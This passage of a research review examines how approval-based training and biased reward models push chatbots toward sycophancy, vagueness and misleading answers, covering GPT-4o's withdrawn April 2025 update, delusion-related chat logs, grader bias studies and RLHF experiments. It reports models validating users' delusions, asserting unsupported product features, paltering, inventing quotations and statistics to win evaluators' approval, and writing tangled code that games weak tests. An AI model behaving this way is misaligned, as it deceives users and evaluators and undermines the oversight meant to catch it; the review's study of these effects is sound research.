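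Mehta and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users, and it fitted the logs much worse. They point out that this is evidence about timing and doesn't prove cause. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, and without one, something else could explain the pattern, such as the subject of the conversation. Once a user and a chatbot are discussing a faster-than-light engine, many of the messages on both sides will probably endorse it, whether or not either is persuading the other.

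### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Among the messages in the 19 logs whose model is known, about four fifths are from conversations with GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to this model and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

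OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

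OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

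The trial with users was unlikely to catch this problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that the training had just begun to use as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would get good ratings in both the training and the trial.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

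This is the best-documented case of user approval apparently making a deployed chatbot worse. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe training a version without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also described a model that agreed too readily, not one whose answers lacked substance. The testers who disliked the tone may have noticed both problems, but OpenAI did not discuss this.

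### Awakened chatbots, spirals and patients

In nine of the 19 logs, the user comes to believe that the chatbot is conscious, sometimes believing that they awakened it. In nine logs, including some of the same ones, the user believes they have discovered a hidden truth, such as a new branch of mathematics. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) likewise reports that clinical cases often involve belief in a conscious or all-knowing AI. It interprets these cases as the extreme end of a wider change in what people are prepared to believe about machines, but doesn't measure that change.

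Certain words recur in these conversations, especially "spiral", "recursion", "resonance", "lattice" and "emergence". Moore and colleagues included all five in their definition of mystical themes. Some of the words have exact meanings elsewhere. In programming, recursion means that a procedure calls itself. But such technical meanings don't clarify what one chatbot was claiming when it wrote "I am the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself". The codebook uses this line as an example of a message in which the chatbot does not clearly claim to have a mind.

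It's unclear why the same vocabulary appears in the chatbot conversations of people who have never met. The models may produce it on their own, as copies of Claude did with "eternal" and "dance". Users may also spread it. Pollak and colleagues describe online communities that share the language of spirals and recursion. One of the 19 users had a chatbot write a ritual text to preserve its personality, then pasted the text into new conversations. If people share such texts, a common vocabulary is weak evidence that many chatbots arrived at it independently.

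Doctors have published less than the press coverage might suggest. Moore and colleagues cite a paper by Pierre and others about one patient whose psychosis began while they were using a chatbot, and a review by Olsen and others of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Neither analysed transcripts, so we can't tell from them what kind of language the patients had been reading. According to Pollak and colleagues, some people with chatbot-related delusions had no recorded history of severe mental illness, and many were older than people usually are when they first become psychotic. Chatbots could be affecting people who would otherwise have stayed well, or the cases doctors and journalists notice could be the surprising ones.

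### The lawsuits of 2026

Eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states are suing under consumer protection laws and also accuse the chatbot of encouraging paranoia (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Florida sued in June, and there are dozens of private lawsuits.

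OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and other safeguards for teenagers, and said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

The states still have to prove these allegations. Even if they succeed, we may learn little about vague language, because the complaint about delusions concerns a chatbot that agrees too much. The suits could still help researchers if they make internal test results or complete chat logs public.

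### From cases to rates

Neither study alone shows how common mystical prose is in chatbot conversations. It appeared in two out of five chatbot messages in the 19 logs but was rare in the Claude study. The logs came from people selected because they had become deluded, and the chatbot was mostly GPT-4o. The Claude study sampled users in general, and the chatbot was mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, if it behaved as Claude did. The number of people involved could be much smaller, because a few heavy users could account for many of these conversations. One of the 19 users had 984 separate conversations. If the risk were spread evenly instead, someone who had five conversations a day would expect such a conversation about every nine months.

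*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity to the 0.076% of Claude conversations with severe potential for distortion is a coincidence, because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell, whatever the chatbot had told them, and some of them would have been unwell without it. Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made something up, whether or not the user was ill. Neither company counted how often its chatbot gave an answer that sounded deep but had no content.

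## Whether the models that grade answers prefer vague ones

If a reward model gives vague answers higher scores, the chatbot trained with it will tend to become vaguer. A model judge with the same bias would move vague chatbots up a benchmark's rankings. LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, wrote in 2024 that developers optimise most language models with a reward model or a model judge.

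Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, an advantage of 0.2 gives 55%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%. To measure how vagueness affects the score, researchers need two answers that differ only in vagueness.

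### Rewriting an answer twice

Vague answers might also be shorter or have more typos than specific ones, so comparing the two groups' average scores isn't enough to tell whether a grading model prefers vagueness. It's better to have a language model rewrite a specific answer to make it vaguer, but the rewrite usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observe in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever change they ask for.

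Suppose a reward model takes off one point for vagueness and adds two for correct spelling. A researcher gives GPT-4o a specific answer full of typos and asks for a vaguer version. GPT-4o also fixes the typos, so the new version scores one point higher, and the reward model seems to reward vagueness. Reber and colleagues avoid this mistake by having GPT-4o rewrite the vague version to make it specific again. Both rewrites have correct spelling, and the vague one scores one point lower than the specific one.

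Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right result on average if the side effects of rewriting are about the same in both directions and change the score by the same amount whether or not the text is vague.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method to make matched pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They illustrate these with answers about the benefits of exercise.

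| Feature | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." | "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." |
| Jargon | "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." | "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" |

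### What reward models and people chose

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o write all the answers. For jargon, length and list formatting, the questions came from real chatbot users. Three people from the United States or Britain compared the answers in each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored them as model judges.

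Two figures summarise the results for each feature:

Skew = (pairs in which the rater prefers the version with the feature) ÷ (all pairs)

Miscalibration = (pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently) ÷ (all pairs)

Skew alone can be misleading. If, out of ten pairs, a reward model chose the jargon only in pairs 1 to 5 and people chose it only in pairs 6 to 10, both would have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration would be 100% because they disagreed on every pair.

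| Feature | Skew of people | Average skew of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | well below the models | about 61% |

The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they were roughly neutral toward something people disliked. They chose vagueness more than half the time, but with about 100 pairs the margin of error is around ten percentage points, so the true figure could be barely above half. Miscalibration was over 50% for both features, which means the reward models' choices matched the human majority's no more often than chance.

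Even a modest preference for vague answers could affect a ranking. If two chatbots were equally good but one always gave the vaguer answer, a judge that picked the vaguer answer 61% of the time would put that chatbot about 78 points ahead on the Elo scale, which chess players and some chatbot leaderboards use.

The three model judges also chose differently from people, most of all on length and vagueness. They chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

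Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly a difference in each feature correlated with the choice between two answers. Averaged over the five features, people slightly avoided them (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). The results varied widely between features, and both people and reward models liked list formatting, which is included in these averages.

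### Expert raters and technical questions

We can't conclude much about ordinary users from the vagueness result. Of the 100 questions, 78 came from a human-written set about research in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, and the researchers generated the other 22 on similar topics. Judging the answers took expert knowledge, so three of the researchers did it themselves.

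They agreed fairly well. Based on the agreement rate in the paper, they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs that had a clear majority, compared with about 16% for the lay raters who judged length. But they had already decided that preferring vague answers to scientific questions would be a clear flaw, and they could probably tell which answer was vague. Someone asking a chatbot how to stop procrastinating, by contrast, might well prefer a broad, reassuring overview.

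The two versions in each pair may also differ in breadth. The instructions for the vague version called for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and touches on a wider range of topics, while those for the specific version called for more depth on the most relevant topic, at roughly the same length. So a reward model that chose the vague version may have been rewarding its breadth rather than its vagueness.

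Formatting may have contributed too. For a question about how researchers have studied programs that ask clarifying questions, the vague answer calls the topic a "multifaceted research area" and is organized under headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The specific answer is ordinary prose that covers, among other things, the shift to language models such as BERT. The experts preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. Reward models tend to score lists highly, so the headings could explain some of that difference. Rewriting twice doesn't correct for this if making an answer vaguer adds headings and making it more specific removes them, because the side effects then differ in each direction.

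The jargon result is easier to apply to ordinary users because lay people judged those pairs. They chose the answer with jargon in about 19 of the 91 pairs with a clear majority. Yet jargon had a slight advantage in the data that the reward models learned from. In the 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time.

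These findings are compatible, because in an ordinary pair of answers, the one with technical terms may also reflect more knowledge. But jargon is just a nuisance in a matched pair, where the content is meant to be the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters also notice a feature more when little else differs. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, with no plainer version to compare it with. That situation is closer to Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, in which jargon made circular explanations more satisfying.

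For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% looks roughly as expected from their training data. The models hadn't learned people's dislike of needless jargon because the data hardly showed it. The results for vagueness are harder to explain this way. Vagueness had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the matched pairs, where the experts usually rejected it, so people's choices in the training data don't seem to have favoured vague answers.

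### Adding training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the vagueness preference out of the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to make it vague, and trained the reward models to prefer the winning answer to the vague version. With 1,000 such pairs, skew toward vagueness fell by 29.8 percentage points and miscalibration by 22.7. The same approach lowered miscalibration by 17.0 points for jargon but by only 3.4 points for length, which could be chance.

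The researchers also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, dropped by about 0.9% on average.

This is good evidence that the preference for vague answers isn't built into reward models, but the repair may have side effects. *UNMASK* (2026) finds that RewardBench 2, the successor to that test, contains shortcuts based on length and formatting, so a steady score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a reward model still judges quality well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect training toward another, because reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together. A chatbot that was no longer rewarded for vague overviews might still be rewarded for long answers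 or extra headings. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the repaired reward models, which would have tested this.

### Giving language models the depth scale

An older experiment tested models on the random sentences themselves. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and five other models the thirty vague statements from Pennycook and colleagues' second study, with the original instructions and rating scale. GPT-4's average rating was 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people.

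On the scale Herrera-Berg and colleagues use, 2 means "somewhat profound" and 3 means "fairly profound", but they treat 3 as a neutral midpoint and count lower ratings as "not profound". The average of 2.56 therefore doesn't show that people recognised the sentences as empty. Comparing GPT-4 with people is more informative because it doesn't depend on which rating is neutral.

GPT-4 also rated mundane facts and motivational quotations higher than people did, by about as much as it overrated the nonsense. So its ratings were higher overall, but it wasn't clearly worse than people at telling the nonsense from the other statements. Most of the other models did worse at this, because they overrated the nonsense more than the other statements. The 2015 sentences may have been in GPT-4's training data, but that probably doesn't explain its ratings, because it rated thirty newly generated sentences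 about the same.

The gap disappeared when the prompt included one or three random sentences as examples, with an explanation that they were meaningless. GPT-4's ratings of the nonsense fell to about the human level, while its ratings of facts and quotations didn't change significantly. Asking it to think step by step had no such effect. GPT-4 could apparently tell the sentences apart once the prompt indicated that some might be meaningless, whereas the original instructions give the impression that none are. The participants in 2015 weren't given such examples, so we don't know how much examples would have helped people.

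Herrera-Berg and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model. The version with preference training rated every type of statement higher than the base version did. This suggests that preference training makes a model rate more generously, but the evidence is weak because a base model may continue the text instead of treating the request for a rating as a task.

Models have changed so much since 2023 that these ratings are mainly of historical interest. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2025 or 2026. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes the closest work, a series of tests that Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

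Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He replaced more and more of the words with bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of ten. The models gave high ratings even to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", including when their reasoning features were switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models rated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

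Literary quality and depth are different, and a model could reasonably find the strange version more literary than a flat account of a man in the rain. The article mentions no human ratings, and Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told the news agency AFP that people may not be so different from the models. *What is Good?* (2026) also gives some reason for caution. It had models rate thirty real texts, from Nobel Prize winners to anonymous forum posts, and found the ratings much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary alone. Perhaps fancy words affect ratings more when a text has little else in it.

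### Newer judges and reward models

Recent studies of graders cover many features of style, but rarely vagueness. Formatting has a large effect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five model judges compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bold type or lists. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one.

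| Model judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On a sample of 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The human sample is small, but for the judges at the top of that range the difference is too large to put down to chance. On length, the judges disagreed about padding, but all five usually chose a complete answer over a version of it that Soumik had cut off partway. So a judge can recognise missing content when the omission is obvious, but vague answers rarely break off like that.

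Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had a language model rewrite both answers in pairs that people had already judged. For one test, the model added numbers and complex terms to the worse answer, which is close to the opposite of making it vague, and removed them from the better one. Other tests did the same with length, attractive formatting or a confident tone. The table shows how often a grader that had originally chosen the better answer switched to the worse one.

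| What the worse answer gained | Skywork v0.2 (reward model) | Skywork V2 (reward model) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% | 11.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| Confident tone | 21.6% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Numbers and complex terms | 18.3% | 7.9% | 1.7% |

Skywork v0.2 is one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, so reward models of that generation could favor vague overviews in one experiment and spurious detail in another. This makes sense if they reward the appearance of thoroughness, which an answer can get by touching on everything or by including many figures. V2 was trained on more and better-selected preference data, and its judgments changed much less often. Its lean toward vagueness may have shrunk too, but that is a guess, because Zhou and colleagues did not test pairs of answers that differed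 in vagueness.

Better data hasn't removed every problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models still respond to the phrasing typical of particular model families. Using them to train other models could favour familiar wording over quality.

The most recent model judges seem less likely to favor padded answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the researchers padded the better of two answers, all five judges switched to the other answer often enough to count as biased, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, had favored padded answers. The order of the answers hardly affected the new judges, though it had strongly affected the older ones.

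Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful still changed the newer judges' verdicts. Invented citations did too, usually by making the judges reject the answer that contained them. Some of the citations were implausible, so those rejections may have been sensible. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so Lukassen and colleagues can't say how much of their effect came from tone.

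They also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of grader that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, so developers may use them widely. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional style cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Every test used answers with a known ranking, but Lukassen and colleagues warn that style may matter more when no reference answer exists, such as when a judge must decide whether an explanation would help a lay reader. Vague answers are most likely to go unnoticed in such tasks.

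Some tests include jargon without isolating its effect. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) puts wrong answers in scholarly jargon, but it also adds invented citations and references to institutions. If a judge chose such an answer, we wouldn't know which addition was responsible.

### Correcting leaderboards for style

Leaderboards based on human votes don't depend on a model judge's preferences, but voters have their own. On Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, began offering a version that corrected for style, measured by each answer's length and its number of headings, bold passages and list items.

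A statistical model then estimates the strength of every chatbot and the effect of every style feature at the same time. The probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g·z)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two chatbots, z is the difference in style between their answers, and g is how much voters reward that style. If longer answers win more often across all chatbots, g absorbs the advantage, and a chatbot no longer gets credit for it. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, reports that length had by far the largest effect.

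After the correction, on difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place with a version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. These changes don't prove that voters had been fooled, because longer answers often contain more useful information, and the correction also removes some of the credit for that information. Voters also sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 pairs from Arena in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted, and uses them to test whether reward models reject it too.

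Leaderboards have since corrected for more features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added a correction for emotional tone because recent models seemed more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

None of these corrections would catch a vague answer that was as long, as plainly formatted and as calm as the specific answer beside it. Arena's newest adjustment, an option introduced in 2026 that adjusts scores for factuality, might even help vague answers. If it only takes off points for false statements, a chatbot could avoid losing any by making no claims that anyone could check.

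## What training on human approval does to a model's answers

Even if a reward model prefers vague answers, a chatbot trained with it won't necessarily become vaguer, because there may be easier ways to get a high score. To find out what training changes, researchers have to compare the same model before and after. DeVilling argues that any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy, produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In the two best-known experiments, training made models more misleading, but mostly because they made definite false claims.

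### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues tested two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as assistants in a simulated online shop. The customer sees the prices of three products and asks for one with a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant can see the list of features.

The same team had trained these models for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers, so the training rewarded an imitation of human approval. Each customer dealt with two versions of the assistant, decided what to buy and chose which service was better, all before learning whether the product had the feature. Training then made the assistant more likely to give the kind of answer customers chose.

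For the test, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and wrote three versions of its data. In one the product had the feature, in another it lacked it, and in the third the data didn't specify whether it did. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

| What the data said | Llama 3 8B, before → after training | Llama 2 7B, before → after training |
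|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

Most of this change was toward more definite answers rather than vaguer ones. When the data didn't specify the feature, Llama 3 gave an uncertain answer 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% of the time after, when it usually said yes instead. A customer who buys the product can discover that this answer was false.

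### An index of indifference to truth

The Bullshit Index measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. To estimate a belief, the researchers ask the model whether a statement is true and read off the probability it gives to "yes". They then record whether the model asserted the statement to the customer. The index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are nearly unrelated.

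Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, its average belief is 0.85 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. The correlation between its beliefs and its claims is the difference between these averages, 0.6, divided by the standard deviation of the beliefs, 0.304, and multiplied by 0.5 because it asserts half the statements. That gives 0.99. The table compares this with other patterns of claims.

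| Claims about the four statements | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The third model is a consistent liar. It gets a low score because a liar, as Frankfurt says, has to keep track of the truth.

In the shop, training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still knew the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. That seems right, but the last row of the table shows that the index can rise without indifference to the truth. The model in that row still asserts the statements it believes most. It differs from the first model only in needing less belief to say yes, yet its index is 0.33 higher. The trained assistants may have changed in a similar way, since they still claimed a feature more often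 when the product had it than when it didn't.

The index also can't detect text that asserts nothing, such as "Procrastination is a threshold", because such text has no yes-or-no claim to compare with a belief. When the researchers applied the index to a wider range of assistants, they asked whether each answer explicitly disclosed a known drawback, such as a fund's high risks. An answer that gives pleasantries instead counts as a "no", as does one that denies the risks.

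On that test, GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o mini 0.952, but these scores may not reflect almost total indifference. Every drawback in the test was real and stated in the model's instructions. A model that interpreted those instructions correctly would probably show strong belief in all of the drawbacks, leaving hardly any variation in belief to correlate with its claims. The published correlations also don't match the scores. GPT-4o's is given as −0.13, which would make its index 0.87, so the correlations are probably ten times too large.

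### Four kinds of misleading talk

For a more direct measure of emptiness, Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini label answers for four faults.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive text that gives no usable information | Asked which televisions have an OLED screen, the assistant praises two for "deeper blacks, more vibrant colors" |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | Two televisions "can be equipped with HDR", although the data doesn't specify this |
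| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | An adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | All three microwaves have a quick-start button, although the data doesn't specify this for one of them |

They compared answers before and after training, using questions from the shop, questions about politics, and their own benchmark, BullshitEval. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as a car salesperson or a dating coach. The table shows the increases, which appear to be in percentage points.

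| Fault | Shop | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Meanwhile, the share of the shop assistant's answers that got a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%.

The first row is the most direct evidence so far that training on approval can make answers emptier. The increases outside shopping are much smaller, but the models were apparently trained only on shopping, so some of the effect carried over to unrelated subjects.

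The labels are a weak point, because people barely agree on which answers have these faults. When ten people judged each of 30 answers for empty rhetoric, o3-mini matched the majority on 21. In a second study, 96% of individual judgements agreed with o3-mini's labels for empty rhetoric, but those participants had read its reasoning first. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably swayed them.

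Since o3-mini labelled the answers from both before and after training, some of its mistakes should cancel out when the two sets are compared. They wouldn't cancel if it tended to mistake enthusiastic answers for empty ones and training had made the assistant more enthusiastic.

The faults also overlap. Before training, the assistant told the customer who wanted an OLED television that the data didn't specify the screen type for two of the sets. After training, it said those two sets could have deeper blacks and a wider viewing angle, which are well-known selling points of OLED screens. This counts as empty rhetoric, but it also hints that the sets are OLED, which may be false.

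Prompts can also cause such language. GPT-4o mini's empty rhetoric increased by 20.9% when Liang and colleagues told it to reason step by step before answering, and by 16.0% when they gave it a conflict of interest between serving a company and serving the user. A developer who removed all vagueness from preference training could therefore still get empty answers by telling the chatbot to sell something.

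### Whether empty rhetoric hurt the buyers

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each fault harmed customers. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer had asked for. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible choice scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0. The table shows how the average score changed when an answer had a given fault, with the other three faults held constant.

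| Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering became the most harmful fault, while empty rhetoric did no measurable harm. This makes sense when someone is shopping. A customer told only that a television is stunning still doesn't know whether it has the right screen, and can ask again or leave. But a false or misleading answer about the screen leads directly to a bad purchase.

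The score doesn't show that empty language is harmless in general, because it covers only one decision that depends on one fact. Someone who asks how to stop putting off a tax return and gets a lofty answer misses out on useful advice, and nothing in the shop corresponds to that loss.

### Wrong answers that people approved

Simulated customers might be easier to fool than people. An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used human evaluators to test models before and after preference training.

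In one task, a version of Llama 2 7B answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments. In the other task, DeepSeek Coder 7B wrote programs and was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

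Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
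| Rise in answers that people approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories with both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

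The trained models didn't persuade people by being vague. In one case, when asked whether redirecting money to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds, the original model argued in general terms that publishers would have more to invest. The trained model invented quotations with precise figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, and an evaluator agreed with it because of the statistics. The original model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which people noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent.

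The programs are closer to the worry that obscure text convinces people. After training, the model's incorrect programs were split into fewer named parts and had more tangled logic. People found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

### A repeat with the whole story

These results may depend on flaws in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the average story had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all, so they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original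 training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

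This is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead, but the study is only a partial replication. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the tests with people or retrain the model with the task-specific reward. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problems, but they didn't test whether this affected the result. They say the original team defends the limited information as realistic because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

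Both sides may be right about different kinds of question. When the grader can check an answer, being correct is often the easiest way to get a high score, as the repeat shows. Advice about procrastination or an interpretation of a dream can't be checked this way, so the reward model has to score how good the answer sounds, much as the reward models did in the flawed experiment. That experiment may therefore be a poor guide to questions with checkable answers but still a fair model of those where vague answers are most likely to succeed.

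### Sales pitches and campaign messages

No independent team appears to have repeated the shop experiment. The closest parallel is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), in which two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for audiences simulated by GPT-4o mini. The researchers trained the models on whichever message the audience preferred, and in one version also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

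Misleading or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, but often from a very low level. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. False information in Qwen's social media posts rose the most proportionally, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

The simulated audiences were a reasonable guide to human preferences. People chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original 520 times out of 925 (56.2%).

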